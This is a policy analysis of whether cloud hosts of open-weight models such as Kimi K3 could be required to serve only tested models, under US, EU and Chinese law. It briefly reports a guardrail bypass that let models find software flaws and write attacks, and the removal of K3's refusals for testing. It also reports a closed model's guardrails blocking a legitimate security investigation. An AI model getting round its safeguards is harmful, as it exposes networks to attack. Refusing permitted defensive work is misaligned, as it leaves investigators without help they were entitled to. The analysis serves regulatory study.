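Strict filters can also block legitimate work. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because a closed model's guardrails had blocked its investigation of a break-in. Access for verified customers would help in such cases, but only if a company could get verified before an emergency.

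### Withdrawing approval

Testers may miss a dangerous ability, and users may later find a way past a host's filters. The UK institute planned to run 70 narrow cyber tests on K3 after its weights were released, so even the regulator's view of a model can change within weeks.

The regulator's list of approved hashes could also state the conditions for hosting each model. If new evidence justified a change, the regulator would amend the entry and notify the hosts. Hosts might have 24 hours to suspend a model in an emergency and 30 days in other cases, to give customers time to move their work (both periods are illustrative). On dedicated endpoints, a host would first have to identify every customer who uses the model or a derivative.

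The regulator would suspend only one host's service if the fault lay in that host's filters, but all hosts would have to act if it lay in the model. Approvals could also expire after a year, since new software tools can make an old model more capable.

### What hosts do now

Hosts have much of the technology such a rule would require, but publish little evidence that they test the open models they sell. When Microsoft announced in 2025 that it would host DeepSeek-R1, it said it had evaluated the model's safety. An August 2026 article in Just Security called this the only case in which a major provider had publicly claimed to test a specific Chinese model; Amazon and Google had never made a similar claim.

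Microsoft has since narrowed its position. It states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the risks. A Just Security contributor places Chinese open-weight models in this group. Microsoft also warns that different compliance rules apply to K3, which Fireworks hosts.

A testing rule would have to place the duty on the host, because a customer who wants to misuse a model has no reason to run evaluations, even if the host provides the tools. Microsoft (2026), for example, advertised evaluation tools and built-in safety controls to customers when it added Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 to Foundry in April.

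A regulator could not simply collect existing tests from hosts and developers. Together AI advertises that Moonshot validated its K3 service, but that claim is about quality and performance. Nvidia's catalogue page describes repeated testing as essential before deployment, yet lists K3's testing data and methods as undisclosed. Z.ai published no test results for GLM-5.2's cyber abilities or safeguards.

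### Kimi K3 under a 30-day test

Suppose hosts could not serve K3 until they had the results of a test that took 30 days. If testers had waited for the weights on 27 July, hosts could have started on 26 August, or on 15 August if testers had begun with Moonshot's own service on 16 July.

| Service | Actual date | Delay if testing began on 27 July | Delay if testing began on 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|
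| Baseten | 27 July | 30 days | 19 days |
| Together AI | 29 July (announced) | 28 days | 17 days |
| Fireworks through Microsoft | by 30 July | at least 27 days | at least 16 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | 18 September | none | none |

The rule would have delayed the specialist hosts by two to four weeks and Amazon not at all. Testers can start early only if the developer sells access before it publishes the weights, as Moonshot did. They could buy that access without Moonshot's cooperation, but they could not remove the model's refusals until they had the weights.

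A provisional approval could shorten the wait. CAISI and its British partner published their cyber results before the weights were released. Hosts could have started offering the model on 27 July, with strict filters on cyber requests, while testers spent the next 30 days examining the weights. However, this would expose the public to any biological or loss-of-control risk that the first tests had not covered.

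Based on the published results alone, K3 would probably have received conditional approval. It could complete a simulated attack, though rarely, and its own safeguards did not stop it from trying. A host would have had to show that its filters blocked such work or that only verified customers could use the model for it.

#### Paying for the test

The computing for such a test is cheap. DeepInfra reports that Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of general benchmarks on K3 in July 2026. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, would cost at most about $860 at the average agent price calculated earlier, $0.86 per million tokens. A dedicated server with eight B300s would cost about $13,000 for 30 days at the owner's rate. Specialists' time would cost far more, especially in biology.

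Suppose testing the weights costs $500,000, testing each host's service costs $50,000, and ten hosts want to offer K3. These costs are illustrative, but ten is close to the nine providers that DeepInfra lists. If the hosts split the cost of testing the weights equally, each pays $100,000 in total. If the first host to apply pays for that test alone, it pays $550,000 in total and the others pay $50,000 each.

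The first host would get little in return, because every other host could use the same result on the same day. Each host therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. If each of the ten hosts expected a profit of $200,000 from K3, together they would earn $2 million, four times the cost of the test. But no single host would pay $500,000 to earn $200,000, so the model might go untested.

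Based on the earlier figures for prices and hardware, a large, busy host that charged DeepInfra's price and gave Moonshot 30% would keep about $0.52 per million tokens after hardware costs. To recover its share, the host would have to process about 960 billion tokens if that share were $500,000, or 96 billion if it were $50,000.

One solution is to share the cost with hosts that join later. An eleventh host would pay one-eleventh of the $500,000, or about $45,500, and each of the first ten would get back about $4,500. The regulator could also divide the cost in proportion to the number of tokens each host serves, which would be easier on small hosts. A host with 40% of the traffic would then pay $200,000.

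Public funding would remove the reason to wait. At the illustrative price, the $60 million a year proposed for CAISI would pay for 120 tests of model weights a year if the agency spent it on nothing else. Taxpayers would cover part of the cost of selling commercial models, but every host and customer could use the results.

Moonshot could also pay, since it earns a share of the hosts' sales. At 30% of DeepInfra's price, it would recover $500,000 after hosts had processed about 2 trillion tokens. The regulator could not force a company in China to contribute, but American hosts could make payment a condition of their contracts with Moonshot.

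## United States law on cloud providers and hosted models

No US federal rule appears to require hosts to serve only tested models. At the start of December 2026, the federal review of new models was voluntary, the Commerce Department's newest rule on cloud computing dealt with access to chips, and the main bills on AI testing were still pending in Congress.

Without new legislation, an agency that wanted to bind hosts would have to use a law written for another purpose. The candidates are export controls, emergency economic powers, the rules on foreign technology in American supply chains, and duties on cloud providers. All of them apply only when something foreign is involved, such as a customer, a supplier or a data centre abroad. But a general testing rule would also have to cover an American model that an American host sells to an American customer.

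### The voluntary review of new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government over the release of frontier models. The White House then wrote a framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

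The news report *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy. They said the review would look at the cybersecurity risks of the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to open-weight models.

It is unclear whether the exemption covers open models from every country or only American ones. Dahlkamp and colleagues' sources mentioned no national limit, but only the framework itself could settle this. The answer makes little difference for Kimi K3, because a review aimed at American developers would leave out Moonshot with or without an exemption, and Moonshot could decline to take part anyway. The exemption matters more for a model like Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, because without it the government could ask Meta for access before the company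 publishes the weights.

As reported, the review is also an arrangement between the government and a model's developer. A host such as Fireworks or Amazon does not have to submit anything and faces no penalty under the review for selling a model that skipped it.

For closed models, the review may not be fully voluntary in practice. Conner's title calls it a "de facto" licensing system. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), one developer agreed in late June to release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. By then, the government had shut down access to two models from another developer, Anthropic.

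### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic then needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to public reports cited by Mondaq, an American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' guardrails that let users have the models look for unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them.

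Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter contained no exemptions for Fable 5, which became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the original order.

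The case shows how much control a government can have over a hosted model. Officials wrote to one company, and users around the world lost access without anyone having to recover a copy. Two weeks later, the government could reopen one model to selected customers. A testing rule might similarly limit a risky model to verified customers.

But although the order was aimed at foreign users, Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not separate the two groups in time. A host told to restrict a model to verified customers overnight would have the same problem unless it had already checked who its customers were.

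The legal basis for the order is disputed. The department relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Mondaq analysis calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person.

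The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. But its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreign customer's remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the provider does not hand over technology or source code. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

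If the courts accept the department's reading, the department could send similar letters to other companies that sell AI services to foreigners. If they reject it, export law will do little to restrict hosted access, even to closed American models.

### Why export controls fit Kimi K3 badly

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model, and Moonshot faced threats of sanctions. American hosts still began selling Moonshot's K3 on the day the weights came out, and Amazon added it in September. The threats were aimed at Moonshot and placed no legal duty on hosts, whereas the letter to Anthropic bound the company that controlled access.

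A letter like the one sent to Anthropic would also achieve less against K3. Anthropic could switch off its models for everyone, but K3 has at least eight hosts, two of them Chinese, and an unknown number of private copies. The department would have to write to every American host, and customers could still switch to foreign ones.

The larger difficulty is that K3 came into the United States from abroad. An American host that serves it to an American customer exports nothing. Export regulations also generally exclude published software and technology, and Moonshot has published K3's weights.

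The Biden administration added an export control on model weights in January 2025, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes it as covering only certain advanced closed-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control, and removed it from the regulations in November 2026. The regulations therefore no longer contain an entry for model weights that officials could extend to open-weight models.

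The department could add Moonshot to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A host might then need a licence to send Moonshot technical information. It would not need one to run weights it had already downloaded, because the list restricts only what Americans send to a listed company.

### Emergency powers and supply-chain rules

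The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 can apply both to what Americans supply to foreign persons and to what they receive from them. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block transactions involving property in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury usually does this by adding the person to a sanctions list.

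Sanctions of this kind on Moonshot would affect hosts mainly through K3's licence. Large hosts could no longer lawfully sign the agreement the licence requires or pay Moonshot a share of their revenue. A host below the licence's $20 million threshold could argue that it only uses a public file, but it would still be taking a legal risk because Moonshot holds rights in that file.

The president cannot use the Act to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", in any format or medium. In 2020, the first Trump administration tried to use the Act to forbid American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal courts blocked the prohibitions, partly because the app carried informational materials.

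A host could make the same argument about K3, whose answers are mostly text. The government could reply that a model that can break into a company's network is a tool, not a publication. Both descriptions fit K3, and the courts do not appear to have decided which one should govern.

The supply-chain rules come from a 2019 executive order issued under the same Act. They let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary if they pose an unacceptable risk. The department used this power in June 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. A host that runs K3 uses software from a Chinese developer, so these rules are probably the best fit for the Just Security proposal to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models.

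The department can also allow a transaction on conditions instead of prohibiting it. For example, it could let American hosts serve a Chinese model only after the model passed a test and the host installed certain filters. This would be the closest the government could come to a test-before-hosting rule without a new law.

Such a rule would cover only models from foreign adversaries, so K3 would need a test but an American or French model with the same abilities would not. Derivatives would also cause disputes. If an American company did extensive further training on K3 and sold the result under another name, officials would have to decide whether it was still Moonshot's technology. The methods for comparing weights can show that the model descends from K3, but they cannot show at what point it becomes an American product.

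### The know-your-customer proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) traces the rule to President Trump's 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Providers would have had to verify customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. The department could also have ordered providers to cut off particular foreign customers, or every customer in a country with many malicious users. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, and each restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department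 extended it.

The proposal would have done little about shared endpoints. The 2021 order covered only services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". Someone who rents bare machines can do that, but a customer of a shared endpoint can use only the models the host has installed. Dedicated endpoints are harder to classify, because the customer supplies the weights and the host supplies the software that runs them.

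For rented machines, the proposal would have given investigators the customer's verified name but no information about the model, unless the customer was training one. If a foreign customer had rented eight B300s to run K3, the provider would have had to verify the customer's identity but not report anything.

Welch also raises the problem of evasion. A foreign developer with enough money to train a frontier model could afford shell companies and false documents. Running K3 for an afternoon costs far less than training a model, so many more people could try to evade a check on inference, although most would have less money to spend on evasion.

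Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for requiring reports of training runs. The 2021 order stayed in force, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. In mid-November 2026, BIS released a rule against this practice, which it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public had commented. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the effective date was 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

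Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across all the chips. Each chip's figure is twice the peak rate of its basic arithmetic operation multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

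National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 223 of the newer B300s, would exceed the threshold. Its per-chip figures can also be applied to the hardware K3 needs.

| Computing provided to Chinese companies | Processing performance | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One K3 server with 8 B300s | 432,000 | 3.6% |
| Two K3 servers with 8 B200s each | 576,000 | 4.8% |
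| 27 K3 servers with 8 B300s each | 11.7 million | 97% |
| 8,000 H200s | 127 million | 10.6 times |

A foreign data centre could therefore run 27 K3 servers for Chinese companies without reaching the threshold. At about 100 requests each, the servers could handle about 2,700 requests at once.

#### Whether the rule covers inference

The rule covers inference only because it counts computing for any purpose. It treats a Chinese company that runs a model on rented chips the same as one that trains a model on them. The only exemption by type of use is for systems that recommend products or content. Running such a system is a form of inference, so the rule would have little need to exempt it if inference did not count. BIS's earlier guidance was narrower. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a May 2025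 policy statement about chips used to train models for Chinese parties.

The new rule could therefore affect Moonshot's own service. If the 8,000 accelerators it reportedly wanted to rent in Europe were H200s, they would exceed the threshold more than tenfold, and the companies supplying or operating the chips would need a licence. An American company could rent the same chips to serve K3 to European customers without meeting this requirement.

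A host from another country can also come under the rule through its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as explaining that the requirement applies when a data centre's customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI, and D:5 is the group of embargoed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also concludes that a licence is needed when companies use remote access to supply models to these countries.

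Suppose a Japanese host rents 300 B300s in South Korea and uses all of them to sell K3 to Chinese companies. The chips provide 16.2 million units, so their supply would require a licence. It would not require one if the host sold K3 only to Japanese companies. The results would be the same for any other model, whether or not it had passed a safety test.

By its terms, the rule also does not apply to computing rented in American data centres, because chips installed there have not been exported, according to National Law Review. The many hosts that run K3 in the United States are therefore outside the rule, even when their customers are Chinese.

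#### A possible model for a duty on foreign hosts

Through this rule, the United States can impose duties on data centres it does not directly control. Anyone who supplies the chips must obtain evidence that the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

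The duties continue after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a data centre's operator must obtain authorisation if it begins providing computing above the threshold to Chinese companies. An operator that was already doing so before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS could in principle license chip exports on the condition that the foreign data centres receiving the chips agree to keep untested models off them. It has announced no such condition, which would be hard to enforce on rented machines because their owners do not normally know which model is running.

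BIS may not have the authority for all of the current rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new power, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS nevertheless says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023.

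Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. This would give chip controls a firmer legal basis, but it would not require anyone to test a model.

### Federal bills and state laws

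American laws on frontier AI mostly put duties on the company that trained the model, which is usually not the host. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for example, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but their models do not have to pass a test.

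The California law's duties apply only when a frontier developer deploys a model, although a host also "deploys" a model in the law's sense by making it available to others. Amazon meets the revenue test and trains its own models, but it did not train K3, so selling K3 on Bedrock does not make Amazon responsible for K3 under this law.

A host that carried out a very large training run on top of K3 might be its developer, because California counts fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A host that only compressed K3 would not be its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to bring it close to the California law, also puts its main duties on developers.

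The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to mandatory testing. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. A host could not easily tell whether K3 exceeds this threshold, or any other based on training compute.

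Under the Great American AI Act, a bad result from auditors vetted by CAISI would bind cloud providers only if the law treated selling access to another company's model as putting that model on the market.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act at the end of November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would override state AI laws only if they were less strict, so a state could still require hosts to serve only tested models even if Congress did not.

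Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Sponsors of any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 must reintroduce it in the new Congress, and they could then add hosts explicitly. They might define a covered host as any company that sells outsiders access to a covered model on hardware it controls, whether or not it trained the model. This would include Baseten and Amazon. The bill would need separate wording for routers, and for resellers such as Microsoft when Fireworks runs the model.

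Congress has already passed one law that restricts a foreign company's product through the businesses that distribute and host it. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Without a sale, the act prohibited app stores and internet hosting companies from carrying the app, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. These companies were easier to regulate than TikTok's owner in Beijing, just as American hosts are easier to regulate than Moonshot.

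The same law shows that the effect of such a duty depends on the government's willingness to enforce it. The law took effect in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it while negotiations over a sale continued. During that time, app stores and hosting companies went on serving TikTok despite the law's penalties.

### Free speech and the sale of access

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and it may apply differently to publishing a model's weights than to selling access to the model. A law against publishing weights would face a serious challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts are also especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require permission before someone may publish.

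Weights differ somewhat from source code, however, because programmers can read code, but nobody can understand a model by reading its 2.8 trillion numbers. Protection is limited even for code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. The order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

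A test-before-hosting rule leaves the weights online, so researchers can still download K3, study it and publish what they find. The rule restricts companies that run the model for paying customers. Because this looks more like regulating a commercial service, the rule should be easier to defend than a ban on publication.

Hosts could still make a free-speech argument, because their service produces text. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined early in the case to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

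Customers could also claim a right to receive a model's answers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The First Amendment protects American hosts and their customers, but probably not Moonshot, since the Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under it.

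The closest precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening more speech than necessary. It accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data but stressed that its ruling was narrow.

Under this standard, whether a testing rule is lawful would depend heavily on what the test measures. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network has a purpose unrelated to the model's opinions. A regulator that refused approval because K3's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party would be suppressing a point of view, which courts almost never allow. The Just Security proposal to test for political alignment could therefore endanger an otherwise lawful rule if the results affected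 approval.

The procedure would also matter if courts treated approval as a licence to speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick review by a judge. A testing rule with an open-ended wait, like the wait for CAISI's results on DeepSeek-R1, would be much harder to defend than one with a fixed deadline, after which a host could serve the model unless the regulator had given a reason to refuse.

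## European Union and Chinese law on hosted models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models mainly by placing duties on the companies that develop them. China instead requires approval for services that offer AI to the public, whoever developed the underlying model. In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on its largest models.

### Who counts as the provider in Europe

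The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The chapter's duties apply to a model's "provider". According to the European Commission, a provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, for payment or for free. Providers outside Europe have the same duties as European ones.

Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that a developer can do this through a software library, a cloud service or an API, which other programs use to send requests to a model. If Europeans could use Moonshot's own K3 service or download the weights, Moonshot placed K3 on the market and is its provider. A European company that later runs the same weights is not the provider, because it did not develop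 K3 and was not the first to offer it.

The Act places duties on importers and distributors of AI systems, which are products built around a model. It has no equivalent category for a company that passes on the model itself.

The legal position changes if the developer refuses to supply the EU, as Tencent does in its licences for several of its open Hunyuan models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that builds an excluded model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines the same way. Both describe companies that build the model into an AI system, so it is less clear whether a host that only sells API access would also become the provider.

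| Situation | Provider of the model under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes K3, and a European host runs it unchanged | Moonshot |
| The host compresses K3 or fine-tunes it lightly | Moonshot |
| The host retrains K3 with more than a third of the original computing | The host, for the altered model |
| A developer excludes the EU, and another company sells a product there that contains the model | The company selling the product |
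| A developer excludes the EU, and a host sells API access there | Unclear |

### When altering a model makes the host a provider

A host becomes a provider if it changes a model enough to significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models), according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The usual test is whether the host used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says hosts will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

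If a host does not know how much computing the developer used, as with K3, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about three months to do that much training. That is more than 200 times the 10,000 accelerator-hours suggested earlier as a trigger for retesting a derivative.

Almost no host will therefore become a provider by fine-tuning K3. Removing K3's refusals could make the model far more dangerous, but it takes too little computing to meet the compute threshold. Because that threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change greatly increases systemic risk, although its own FAQ would make that argument harder.

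### Duties that open models keep

The Act treats open models more leniently unless they pose systemic risk. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* explains that developers of open models without systemic risk do not have to prepare technical documentation or give information to companies that build on their models. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

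The exemption also does not cover all open-weight models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit it to models whose licence meets certain conditions and whose developer does not monetise them. K3 would probably fail both requirements, because its licence requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement and Moonshot wants a share of their revenue.

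A model with systemic risk loses the exemption completely. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 2023 American reporting threshold. The Commission can also designate models below that level. By the earlier estimate, K3 would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 is probably above the threshold.

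Providers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks, although protecting weights from theft achieves little once the weights are public. Providers run the tests themselves and do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This delay covers DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, but not K3.

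### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the office can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and issue fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

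The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations of advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, says that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission did not name any of them, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

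If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It would not need the developer's cooperation to evaluate an open model, so staffing may be a greater constraint. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A recital to the Act, included on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 94*, says that the office should be able to use independent experts.

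Article 93 contains the strongest power. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article, reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

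The legal text is more limited than Regnier's remark suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, as consolidated in July 2026, the Commission "may request providers" to do three things:

- comply with their duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

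The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any open-weight model.

### Whether an order could bind an independent host

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers only providers. The Commission could ask Moonshot to withdraw K3, but the article gives it no express power over a separate company that runs K3 unchanged. The Commission could act against a host only if the host had become the provider, either by retraining the model or by selling a model whose developer had excluded the European market.

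A request to Moonshot could still affect hosts indirectly. Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans, take down the weights and, where its contracts allow, end its agreements with larger hosts. It could also offer the Commission a binding commitment to sign European agreements only with hosts that use certain filters. But hosts below the licence's $20 million threshold have no agreement for Moonshot to end, and the copies they have already downloaded would keep working.

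Article 79 also lets national authorities order the "relevant operator" of an AI system that breaks the Act to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Operators include providers, distributors and professional users. A host that puts K3 behind its own chat page offers an AI system, so such an order could bind the host directly. A bare API may not count as an AI system, because it gives customers only the model.

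Even for a chat page, Article 79 is a poor substitute for a testing rule. The authority must find that the system breaches a duty in the Act, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act does not generally require a host to test another company's model for dangerous abilities before building a chat page on it, so an authority might have no breach to act on even if it knew the model was dangerous.

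### China's approval system for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public in mainland China. They define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer such a service, including through an API. This definition can cover the host of a shared endpoint, whether or not it trained the model.

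If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, the regulator also reviews the model behind a public chatbot, through a separate filing, before the chatbot can launch. The provider applies through the regulator's provincial office, which examines the application before the national office decides.

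Just Security cites this system in reply to the objection that China would not submit its models to American tests, noting that China already screens foreign models before they can reach its own public. The comparison is fair for public services, but the measures exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company can therefore run K3 internally without filing, just as an American rule requiring tests before hosting would not cover a company that runs the model on its own server.

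#### Services built on another company's model

The Cyberspace Administration of China has a lighter procedure for companies that use a model someone else has already filed. A company whose app calls a filed model directly, through an API or otherwise, registers with the local internet office instead of going through the full national process. The app must also show users the model's name and filing number.

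By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing, 238 of them that year. Local offices had registered another 105 apps and features that used filed models. By the end of March 2025, the number of national filings had reached 346.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee linked the two procedures in a technical document, which told companies that built a service on another developer's model to use only a filed one. A start-up could therefore build a public chatbot on a filed Chinese model, but not on an unfiled foreign model it had downloaded. This is close to a list of approved models for hosts, and part of it is easy to check because the filing numbers are public.

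The app's provider is still responsible for what users see. If the app produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the problem. The model's filing does not transfer this duty to the model's developer.

#### What the tests cover

The 2024 document also explains how companies should test their services. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The first group includes terrorism, violence, and calls to overthrow the government.

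The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

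None of these tests measures how well a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. A model could excel at hacking and still pass if it avoided prohibited content. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The tests also mainly examine the service, so keyword filters and other controls can help it pass. Nobody has to measure what the model could do after a user removed its refusals. A regulator worried about downloaded weights could therefore learn from the Chinese procedure but would need different tests.

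#### Enforcement

Chinese regulators can warn a provider, can order it to correct a problem, and can suspend its service if it refuses. They can also impose penalties under the country's cybersecurity and data laws. For services based abroad, the Cyberspace Administration can ask other bodies to take "technical measures", which can mean blocking access.

In April 2025, the administration began a campaign against AI misuse, including services that had not completed the required filing. By June, it reported action against more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products, roughly ten times the number of services on the national list at the end of March. The total also included products that broke other rules. Even though China closely controls its internet companies, unfiled services evidently remained common enough to need a campaign.

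### The draft export controls of October 2026

The filing system does not stop a Chinese developer from sending a model abroad, but a proposed change to China's export rules would stop some models. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports.

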